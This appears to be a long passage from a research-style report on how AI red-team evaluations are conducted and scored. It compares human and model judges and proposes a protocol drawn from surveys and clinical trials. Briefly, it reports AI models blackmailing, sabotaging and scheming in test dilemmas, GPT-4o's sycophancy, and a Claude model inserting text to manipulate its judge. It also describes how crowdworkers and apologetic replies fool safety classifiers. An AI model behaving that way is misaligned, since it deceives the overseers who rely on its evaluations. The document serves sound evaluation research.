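A retest by outsiders would have helped settle the matter. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed the results largely to the problem with harmful system prompts, which it had not yet fixed in that snapshot. It had no Apollo results for the final model, so it used similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved about as well as other released models. That may be right, but the independence of Anthropic's own tests was in dispute.

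### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments at Anthropic that are directly relevant to this dispute. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

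| Extra training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.)

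The last two datasets look equally good on this test but not in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow training on dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

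Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, showed a similar pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differed in many other ways.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour depended on being called Claude. A team whose probes always called it Claude would have underestimated its misbehaviour.

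Breadth may be only part of the reason the advice data did better. Before training on it, the researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The advice data therefore differed from the other datasets in answer quality as well as subject. The experiment still shows that two models can score almost the same on the test that guided their training but differently elsewhere.

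A fix may also wear off with further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from training on documents about the constitution survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round was itself aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic separately had AI agents search for ways to fix alignment failures, but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

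### Evaluators who adapt to each snapshot

Retraining also changes the probes, because once a developer has fixed the failures that evaluators found, the old approaches stop working and evaluators try new ones.

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes this process in detail. The model was a classifier that detects offensive messages, not a chatbot. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe, with two tries for each point so that they could learn from its response. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process twice.

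| Offensive messages | Contain profanity | Contain "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written with no classifier to beat | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The workers stopped using obvious swear words and turned to negation and figurative language. Their average scores also fell from round to round. This suggests that the classifier was improving, but it does not show by how much, because the workers had changed their attacks by the end.

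The saved messages allow a better comparison, but the way they were selected biases it. Dinan and colleagues scored each classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the messages from round 3, the classifier that the workers had just beaten scored 0 and its successor scored 59.9. The first score had to be 0 because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled that classifier. This is an extreme case of the selection that produces regression to the mean.

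The classifier from one retraining earlier is a fairer baseline, since the workers in round 3 did not have to beat it. It scored 32.1, so the improvement was closer to 28 points than to 60. Retraining also lowered the score on ordinary comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, from 83.3 for the original classifier to 78.0 after three rounds. Testing only on the new attacks could not have shown this decline.

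Meta's second number, successful prompts per person per hour, avoids this kind of selection because red-teamers write new prompts for each version. But Meta defines it relative to a particular set of experts, so the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 reflects both the model's improvement and any change in the experts' skill.

Agreement between raters can change across rounds of retraining, even if the raters do not. In Meta's safety tests, raters agreed less on batches from models that gave harmful replies more often. As a model improves, a team may therefore see agreement rise and wrongly conclude that its raters have become more careful.

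### When testers and metrics disagreed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

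The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. A small number of users in a trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI released the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

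The favorable results from OpenAI's user trials were not fully independent of the model's training. The trials' measures include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings of the same kind. Any flattery that the training encouraged was therefore likely to score well in the trials. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behavior, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

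OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't conclude that testers' intuition should always outweigh metrics. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their warning carried little information. Company-wide testing before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced over 100 formal reports but no major new concerns about alignment, and Anthropic treated that as only weak reassurance.

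Vague unease is still a good reason to look further. The testers could have identified the replies that bothered them, and other people could have compared those replies blind with the previous model's. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such judgements even when user trials look good, and has begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests would probably have caught the April update, but they will become weaker evidence too if future training aims at passing them.

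## What changes when models do the interviewing and scoring

Human evaluators and raters get tired, hear rumours about the new snapshot and leave for other jobs. Models seem to avoid these problems, because a developer can start every conversation or scoring task with a fresh copy, repeat it thousands of times and keep the same version for months. Many researchers already use models to score replies. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviews, 39 used a specialised classifier, 35 used a language model and only 13 used people.

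Using models as raters has some real advantages. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, and had most of them score 1,400 American essays as well. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460. No exam board could afford to have twelve people mark every essay three times. Because the data had no gaps, Sunkavalli could compare the judges' severity using plain averages and use a Rasch model only as a check.

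### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The variance components for the Brazilian essays show how much repetition can achieve:

| Source of variation in scores | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| The judge's severity | 16.7% |
| The judge's reaction to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
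| Chance differences between repeats | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the value in the last row. Even a hundred repeats would not reduce the judge's severity or its reactions to particular essays. On three of the four sets of American essays, even the best judge's averaged scores were further from the human scores than two trained humans' scores were from each other.

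Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, also found that models judging safety were consistent but often disagreed with people. They asked eleven models which of two replies was safer. When they repeated the task with the temperature set to zero, no model changed more than 5.7% of its verdicts, but the models agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 62% to 71% of the time.

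Even small differences between repeated runs can change the ranking of two target models with close scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares the effects of rerunning a fixed judge and moving to its next version. On one benchmark, the top-ranked model changed between runs about 12% of the time with one version of Claude Sonnet as the judge and 15% with the other.

### Severity and wording

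Sunkavalli's judges differed widely in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below it. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may not be a good standard, but the 219-point gap between the two judges does not depend on them.

Correlation with human scores, the usual check, would not have revealed this gap, since all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. As with attack success rates, severity matters most when there is a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge failed 56% of all the essays despite human scores high enough to pass. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced these wrong fails to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed.

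Trained human raters differed much less in severity. On the American essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the eleven models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair's.

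The wording of the scoring instructions also affected how judges ranked from strict to lenient. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese scoring guide, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.89), but with the English guide the correlation was only 0.56. Model interviewers are sensitive to instructions too, as seen with Feffer and colleagues' simulated attackers and Anthropic's leading interviewers.

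The results for halo are less clear. In the planned comparison, the models' general impressions seemed to affect their separate marks about as much as trained people's do, or more. But the models had scored Brazilian essays and the people American ones. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same American essays, none showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and admits that a less welcome first result might not have prompted the extra check. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo, and this is easy to do with a red-team form.

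### A new version is a new rater

Replacing a judge with its successor looks like routine maintenance, but it has the same effect as replacing a human rater. Sunkavalli measured five such changes on identical essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
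| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer cannot predict the next shift from the last. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average score would fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed.

Four of the five version changes measurably affected agreement with human scores. Sunkavalli had expected them to alter severity but not agreement, which would have made them hard to notice. Rescoring a fixed set of essays was a more efficient check, and it also showed the direction and size of the shift. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, while the 19-point shift took about 100.

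Subtracting a constant does not always correct a judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in a judge's average from changes in how it weighs the criteria and how finely it separates good work from bad. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, a Mistral judge gave 93% of the items in one pool the same score, and no correction to those scores can recover the differences between those items.

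A judge model's scoring can also change while its version stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a silent change of scoring policy by keeping the same model and instructing it to be stricter, for example by choosing the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. A developer therefore has to keep the prompt fixed as well as the model.

Developers cannot always keep using the same judge. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the American ones. A developer who uses a judge through a provider may likewise be unable to rescore last year's transcripts with it. Downloading an open-weight model avoids this problem, but that model may be a worse judge.

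### Judges of attack success

Essay scoring is a convenient test because plenty of human scores exist. With red-team transcripts, judges may also disagree about what counts as a success.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source program that sends a model a fixed collection of attacks and scores its replies. They rescored the same replies using the language model Grok 4.1 instead of Garak's scorers. The old and new scorers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

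Most of Garak's scorers look for particular words or patterns, so this experiment mainly compares simple rules with a language model. Two language models would probably disagree less. Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference because it had matched one researcher's labels on 93% of 200 replies. Garak's scorers agreed with it 72% of the time, and three language models agreed with it 82% to 89% of the time. The simple rules still did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories.

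The researchers estimate that the choice of scorer could move a success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, in which every error in a category pushes the rate the same way. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

In the experiment in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one classifier scored 4.4% of attacks on Llama 2 as successful and 1.9% of those on Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the opposite ranking, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labels did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

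All eight scorers in that experiment gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 replies, or 89%. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labeled as successes. Like the human raters in earlier examples, the scorers agreed mostly on easy cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrates on difficult cases and compares the verdicts of four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Changing the cutoff did not fix this.

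The judges might do better on ordinary transcripts. This dataset contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. People agreed with the flag in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are plain refusals, and a judge gets all of those right but only half of the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, even though it does no better than guessing on the replies that could be successes.

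Automated attackers can repeat a request many times, which makes a judge's false alarms a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and an attacker tries the same request 100 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Many evaluations count a single flagged reply as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

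### Apologies and other distractions

Judges may also react to features of a reply that are unrelated to safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave their judges two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start. The correct verdict was a tie, because the apology didn't remove any harmful content. Nine of the eleven judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy, one of them by a net margin of up to 98%.

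That figure comes from nearly identical pairs, where a judge has little else to base its choice on. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect, up to about 30 points, but a developer can cancel that out by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

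The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased. If they are not, the bias could easily distort a comparison between snapshots. A snapshot that apologises more often than its predecessor but provides the same harmful content would look safer.

A target model may even try to influence its judge. Anthropic reports that after a model judge repeatedly rejected code from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model added text intended to manipulate the judge. The company saw fewer than ten such cases and thinks this attempt would have fooled few models.

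### Why agreement between copies proves little

If 98 of 100 copies of a judge model call a transcript safe, this mainly shows that the model would probably give the same answer again, because the copies have identical weights and instructions. If the model does not recognise a coded insult, nearly all of its copies will miss it. Members of a human panel can share a blind spot too, but they at least have different histories.

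The design effect for interviewers also applies to judges, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. Copies of a judge that always make the same errors have a ρ of 1, so a hundred of them count as one independent judge.

Using different models as judges helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges from five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 on the main test, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The table shows results for 300 pairs from a separate dataset of safety preferences.

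| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten judges from five small models | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but their majority vote was no more accurate than their individual verdicts were on average. Adding weaker judges, which made different errors, raised the vote's accuracy. This did not hold on the main test, where the three frontier models alone scored 93% and the mixed group scored 92%.

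Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. Some of these apparent errors could be mistakes in the reference labels, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues tested this for the ten small judges by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels, which barely affected the correlation. But small judges make many real errors. For frontier judges that are right 92% of the time, even a few wrong labels could account for much of the overlap.

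*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly finds that two quite different types of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels and made many of the same confident mistakes.

Shared errors can also favour particular target models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models acting as judges of other models' answers to factual questions. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer too. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. In a red-team evaluation, a judge might similarly approve dangerous advice because it would have given the same advice.

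### Where people and models find scoring difficult

A developer might save money by sending people only the transcripts on which model judges disagree. This works best if the same cases are hard for both models and people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tests this with 1,600 news article summaries that eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

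The researchers fitted separate Rasch models to the human and model ratings. They then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the Rasch model's predictions, which accounted for the summary's quality, the raters' severity and the question. Large differences meant that the case was hard to judge.

People and models agreed moderately about quality (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which cases were difficult (0.09). Comparing only the three human experts with the larger models raised the quality correlation to 0.69 but left the difficulty correlation at 0.09. The models had particular trouble judging whether a summary matched its article, while people had more trouble with coherence.

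Three experts provide only a noisy measure of difficulty, so the true overlap may be greater than 0.09 suggests. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and red-team transcripts differ from summaries. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a case is easy because the model judges agree on it. People should also read some of the transcripts on which the models agree.

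### Two investigators for every scenario

Models now conduct many of the conversations as well. For its automated behaviour tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote about 1,150 starting instructions, each describing a scenario. An investigator model simulated each scenario. It could play the user, supply fake tool results, or go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scored the target model's behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

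Anthropic had previously used only an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model favouring its own replies. This time it found that Mythos Preview was much better at bringing out surprising and concerning behaviour, and did so in more realistic scenarios. So it ran every scenario twice for each target, once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards and once with Mythos Preview, for a total of about 2,300 investigations per target.

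The difference between the investigators is an evaluator effect. Anthropic kept it from distorting the comparison by using both investigators on every model.

The choice of investigator affected the specific findings but not the overall trends. No measure showed Mythos Preview to be significantly worse than an earlier model with one investigator and significantly better with the other. Anthropic also saw no sign that the investigators or judges favoured themselves. This is useful evidence, but the test for reversals is lenient, because a measure would pass even if Mythos Preview looked much better with one investigator and no different with the other.

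Each set of investigations used one model as both investigator and judge. If one set has higher deception scores, its investigator may have provoked more deception or its judge may have been stricter. Having each model also score the other's conversations would separate these explanations without new conversations.

Comparing scores from two related models can reveal a bias that only one of them has. If Mythos Preview excused its own behaviour and Opus 4.6 did not, their scores for Mythos Preview should differ by more than their scores for other models. A bias that the two scorers share would not produce this gap. Both are Claude models, so they may have learned similar ideas of what counts as harmful.

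If both judges were equally lenient towards every Claude model, the ranking of Claude models would stay the same. It would be more serious if both judges missed the same kind of behaviour. For example, if neither judge could detect subtle deception, and training had replaced a model's obvious lies with subtle ones, both would score the model as more honest than before.

Anthropic also ran a smaller test with models from other companies, using Petri, its open-source version of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 conducted the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored them. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on safety. This makes it less likely that the good results came from a bias specific to Claude, although Anthropic reports only the average of the three scores, which could hide a generous score from Opus. The test cannot rule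 out errors that models from all three companies share, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are frequent. To find shared errors, a developer needs a check that does not rely on another model's opinion, such as having people read the conversations or running a program that the target claims to have fixed.

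## A protocol for conducting and scoring the conversations

This proposed protocol combines steps from survey research, drug trials, medical exams and studies of red teams. No developer is known to have used all of them together. The protocol suits a developer who wants to know whether a new snapshot is safer than an old one. Someone who only wants to find failures can skip much of it.

1. Evaluators hold some conversations using a fixed core of opening questions and permitted follow-ups, and improvise in others. The developer reports the two sets of results separately.
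2. Software assigns snapshots to evaluators at random and hides which is which.
3. Every session mixes the old snapshot with the new one.
4. People who did not hold a conversation score it.
5. Raters record specific behaviours before giving an overall rating.
6. Evaluators and raters train for the task and have to pass a test.
7. At intervals, raters rescore anchor transcripts without being told which ones they are.
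8. After each retraining, the team brings in some new evaluators and unused probes.
9. The developer publishes the instructions, the number of evaluators and how many conversations each one held.

### Fixed words or fixed meaning

Survey researchers have long argued about how much freedom to give interviewers. In a strictly standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question as written and never explains it, while in a conversational interview, they may explain what the question means after reading it.

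*Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* describes a comparison of the two methods that Conrad and Schober first published in 1997. Professional interviewers asked people questions from US government surveys, such as whether they had bought any household furniture. The respondents answered from fictional receipts and floor plans, so the researchers knew the right answers. The furniture question was easy when the receipt was for an end table but hard when it was for a floor lamp, because respondents could not know that the official definition excludes lamps.

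In the easy cases, nearly all the answers were right in both standardised and conversational interviews. In the hard cases, respondents were right 28% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, which took more than three times as long. A later experiment gave interviewers partial freedom, for example to read out a definition only when a respondent asked for it, and accuracy was in between.

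The researchers also tried both methods on real households. In standardised interviews, 57% of the purchases people listed fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in conversational interviews.

A red-team question can also be ambiguous to a model. Suppose a core question asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. One snapshot answers for an adult and the other for a child, so a rater scores the replies differently even though neither was careless. Allowing a follow-up such as "I'm asking about an adult" would make the replies comparable.

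These experiments support giving interviewers only limited freedom. The interviewers explained concepts using the survey agencies' existing definitions and did not choose the topic. The core should therefore fix the opening questions and supply agreed clarifications and a few neutral prompts, such as "Can you say more?" In a national face-to-face survey, West and colleagues found that conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially increasing interviewer effects. But a red-teamer's follow-up can also put pressure on the model, which was not a concern when interviewers asked people about lamps, so the core should limit the number of follow-ups.

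Interviewers don't always stick to a script. Conrad and Schober (2000) cite a small sample of interviewers at one organisation who departed from strict standardisation 20% of the time on average. At another organisation, the figure ranged from 4% to 36% depending on the question. A red team can prevent most of these departures with software that sends the opening question itself and offers the permitted follow-ups as buttons. The team still needs time to write and try out the questions. The main objection to the core, that a script misses unexpected failures, is discussed below.

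### What structure did for depression ratings

When the psychiatrist Max Hamilton published his depression scale in 1960, he listed the symptoms to rate but not the questions to ask. He wrote that the interview "depends entirely on the skill of the interviewer". Later versions added standard questions and a description of each score. *The Hamilton Rating Scales for Depression* (Carrozzino, Patierno and colleagues, 2020) reviews how well the versions work.

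In one comparison, agreement between raters was 0.78 with an unstructured version of the Hamilton depression scale and 0.95 with a structured version (the GRID-HAMD). Structure seems to help beginners most. Novices reached 0.76 and experts 0.91 with an unstructured version, while inexperienced raters in a different study reached 0.92 with a structured one. Two experienced psychiatrists once reached a correlation of 0.94 without any structure, so a small expert team may gain little from it.

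Raters tend to blur how often a symptom occurs with how intense it is. With the GRID-HAMD, they also score the two separately for most symptoms (*The GRID-HAMD*, 2008). *The new GRID Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* reports that the Japanese version was reliable for both novice and experienced raters, even before training.

Red-team raters could similarly record at which turn the model gave harmful detail, how many replies contained it and whether the model refused at any point before giving an overall rating. Another reason for this order is that expectations swayed the overall impressions of Kent and O'Leary's classroom observers much more than their counts of specific behaviours.

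The form adds a few minutes to the scoring of each transcript, and it covers only failures that somebody anticipated. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and a form without a question about sycophancy would have given them nowhere to record that. The overall rating and a comment box should therefore stay.

### Experience is not enough

In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day. Agreement was 0.93 among experienced raters who had been calibrated, meaning trained in shared scoring conventions, 0.77 among beginners, and 0.55 among experienced raters without calibration. These figures are imprecise, with about ten patients in each group, but they suggest that experienced people bring their own habits, so a developer who hires veteran red-teamers can't assume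 they will agree.

Independent assessors then used the videotapes and transcripts to find the main reason for each disagreement. In 30% of cases, the two raters had asked different questions and so obtained different information. The other 70% came from differences in what the raters noticed, how they interpreted it and which scoring rules they used. The 30% figure is a rare direct estimate of how much disagreement comes from the conversation itself. The share is probably larger in open-ended red-teaming, where evaluators also choose the topic.

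*A new approach to rater training and certification in a multicenter clinical trial* (Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2005) describes a course that tests interviewing as well as scoring. The 46 raters took an online tutorial, then interviewed depressed patients while a trainer listened. Those who failed got feedback and up to two more attempts, each with a new trainer who did not know their earlier results. The trial excluded the three raters who failed all three attempts.

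Average scores rose from 9.05 to 11.58 between the first and second attempts. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, because only raters who had scored badly the first time tried again. The course is at least practical for large teams, since Jeglic, Kobak and colleagues put 109 raters from 14 countries through a similar one in *A novel approach to rater training and certification in multinational trials*.

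A red team could copy this in a day or two. Evaluators would hold core conversations with an unrelated model while a trainer watched, and raters would score transcripts that experts had already discussed.

Someone also has to check the evaluators' work once the evaluation begins. Engelhardt, Feiger and colleagues (2006) had an expert review 104 recorded interviews from two depression trials. The expert rated most of them fair or unsatisfactory on most criteria, and 39% had lasted ten minutes or less. Evaluators who earn a fixed sum per conversation also have a reason to hurry.

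*EFFORT-D*, a trial of running therapy for depression, had its three assessors rate the same patient every month and scheduled more training if their scores differed by more than two points. Such checks miss drift that all the raters share, so the protocol also includes anchor transcripts. Raters need time to read these in every round, and the team should replace some of them regularly because raters may start to recognise them.

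### Actors who play the same patient

Medical schools train actors, known as standardised patients, to present the same case to every student. An evaluator working from a fixed core has much the same job, because both must respond to any reply without changing the test.

*Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness* describes how six research assistants prepared to pose as patients with suspected drug reactions at Jordanian pharmacies. In an eight-hour workshop, they learned exact opening statements, standard answers, neutral prompts and ways to handle unexpected questions. They then rehearsed until they could give all the required information without volunteering other details too early.

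Two raters scored 36 recorded rehearsals, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.95 on individual items. Both raters watched the same recordings, so the kappas show that the checklist was clear, but not that two actors would have got the same advice from the same pharmacist. Each scenario also had its own pair of actors, which makes it hard to separate a difficult scenario from an unusual actor. A red team can avoid that problem by giving each core question to several evaluators and each evaluator many questions.

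Actors seem to find it easier to repeat words than expressions. In *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, different actors playing the same case mostly matched in what they said, but their facial expressions varied significantly. Their portrayals did not change much during the exam. These results are encouraging for typed conversations, but less so for tests of voice models, where tone may matter.

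*Performance of standardized examinees* trained people to play students of known ability. The strong students averaged an estimated 77.3% and the weak ones 44.0%, so the exam scores distinguished the two groups. Reviewers of the videotapes also found 47 places where the scoring did not match what the examinees had learned to do, mostly in communication skills.

A developer could test the evaluators and raters by secretly including a control model with a deliberately planted weakness. If the evaluators do not find the weakness, or the raters do not flag it, a low failure rate for the real snapshots is weak evidence that they are safe. The control would take up some conversations in each round, but few other checks test both groups at once.

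### Hiding the snapshot and separating the scorer

Random assignment and mixed sessions spread differences in skill, practice and fatigue evenly across the snapshots. They require little beyond keeping the old snapshot running. One drawback is that an evaluator who finds a weakness in one snapshot will probably test the other for it straight away. If the order is random, this favors neither snapshot on average, but the two sets of improvised conversations will be more alike than with separate teams.

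It is harder to hide which snapshot is which. Prasad, Udupa and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews*, cut parts out of recorded interviews to keep a second rater blind. Software can remove names and dates from a model's replies, but the style may still reveal which snapshot wrote them. Before anyone sees the results, the team should ask evaluators and raters to guess which snapshot is newer. Many correct guesses may mean the blinding failed, though people may also guess correctly because the new snapshot is safer.

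Drug trials provide some evidence on separate scoring. A clinic that recruits patients for a depression trial has an incentive to rate borderline patients as ill enough to enter. Some trials therefore use centralised raters, who interview patients by video and do not work for the clinic. According to *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, eight to ten centralised raters could replace the 60 to 75 raters in a 30-site trial, and having fewer raters also makes thorough training more practical.

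Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues (2010), in *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial*, had clinic raters and centralised raters interview the same patients. Of the patients whom clinic raters scored above the entry threshold of 17, 35% scored below it with a centralised rater. Patients on placebo improved by 7.52 points according to the clinic raters but 3.18 according to the centralised raters.

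This may be because the clinics inflated the entry scores. But every patient was in the trial because a clinic's rater had scored them above 17, so an independent score would tend to be lower even if the clinics were honest. This is regression to the mean, which also makes flagged probes look better on a rerun. Kobak also worked for MedAvante, a company that supplied centralised raters.

A smaller placebo effect is useful only if it makes an effective drug easier to detect, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In an anxiety trial described in a MedAvante (2010) poster, centralised raters saw less improvement on placebo than the clinics did, but neither group found a significant difference between drug and placebo.

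*Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) compared four trials at one clinic, all of antidepressants that US regulators have approved. The same raters used traditional interviews in two trials and structured, recorded interviews with outside appraisal in the other two. The results were the opposite of what advocates of structured interviews would expect.

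| Interviews | Improvement on drug | Improvement on placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 13.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Structured, recorded and appraised | 13.5 points | 11.5 points |

The drugs clearly beat placebo in the trials with traditional interviews but not in those with structured ones. The interview format may not explain the difference, because the analysis included only 20 placebo patients from the trials with structured interviews, and those trials required more severe depression at entry. Khan and colleagues also cite an older analysis in which, by contrast, a drug's advantage was much larger when interviewers kept to a set format and took enough time.

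The main reason for a red team to use separate scorers is that evaluators who score their own conversations are judging their own success. This conflict of interest is a good reason even without proof that outsiders score more accurately. Separate scoring requires someone else to read every transcript, and that reader may not understand why a reply is dangerous. Evaluators should therefore still record their own ratings and reasons, which the scorers see only after giving their own ratings.

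### After retraining

New evaluators and probes help show whether a snapshot has learned one team's habits, as BERT learned the habits of the people who wrote its training questions. But new evaluators need training and may find fewer failures at first, and new probes may be easier or harder than the old ones. The team should therefore test both snapshots with the full set of evaluators and probes, so that these differences affect both failure rates equally.

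Publishing the instructions and the number of evaluators takes almost no effort. Feffer and colleagues showed with simulated attackers that changing the instructions can move a success rate by several points, and readers can't account for a change they don't know about. Reports in other fields often omit such details. Of 63 reports on depression trials in two leading journals, only 11 gave the number of raters. Ahmad and colleagues note that developers might disclose which versions of a model they tested and when, as well as the testers' backgrounds.

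The best argument against publishing the protocol is that attackers could learn from the probes and developers could train on them. A developer can address most of this objection by publishing the general instructions, retiring some probes each round, and releasing only the retired probes that are harmless.

### Whether a script defeats the purpose

People red-team largely to find failures that nobody predicted, and a list of questions doesn't cover those. Even without a script, Anthropic's crowdworkers missed types of attack that the company's researchers later found. OpenAI often gives red-teamers open-ended instructions when looking for new risks, and specifies the domains in advance for more structured tests.

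Evaluators improvise in some conversations to look for new failures, and ask core questions in others to measure whether known failures have become rarer. When an evaluator finds a new failure by improvising, the team can write core questions about it for the next round.

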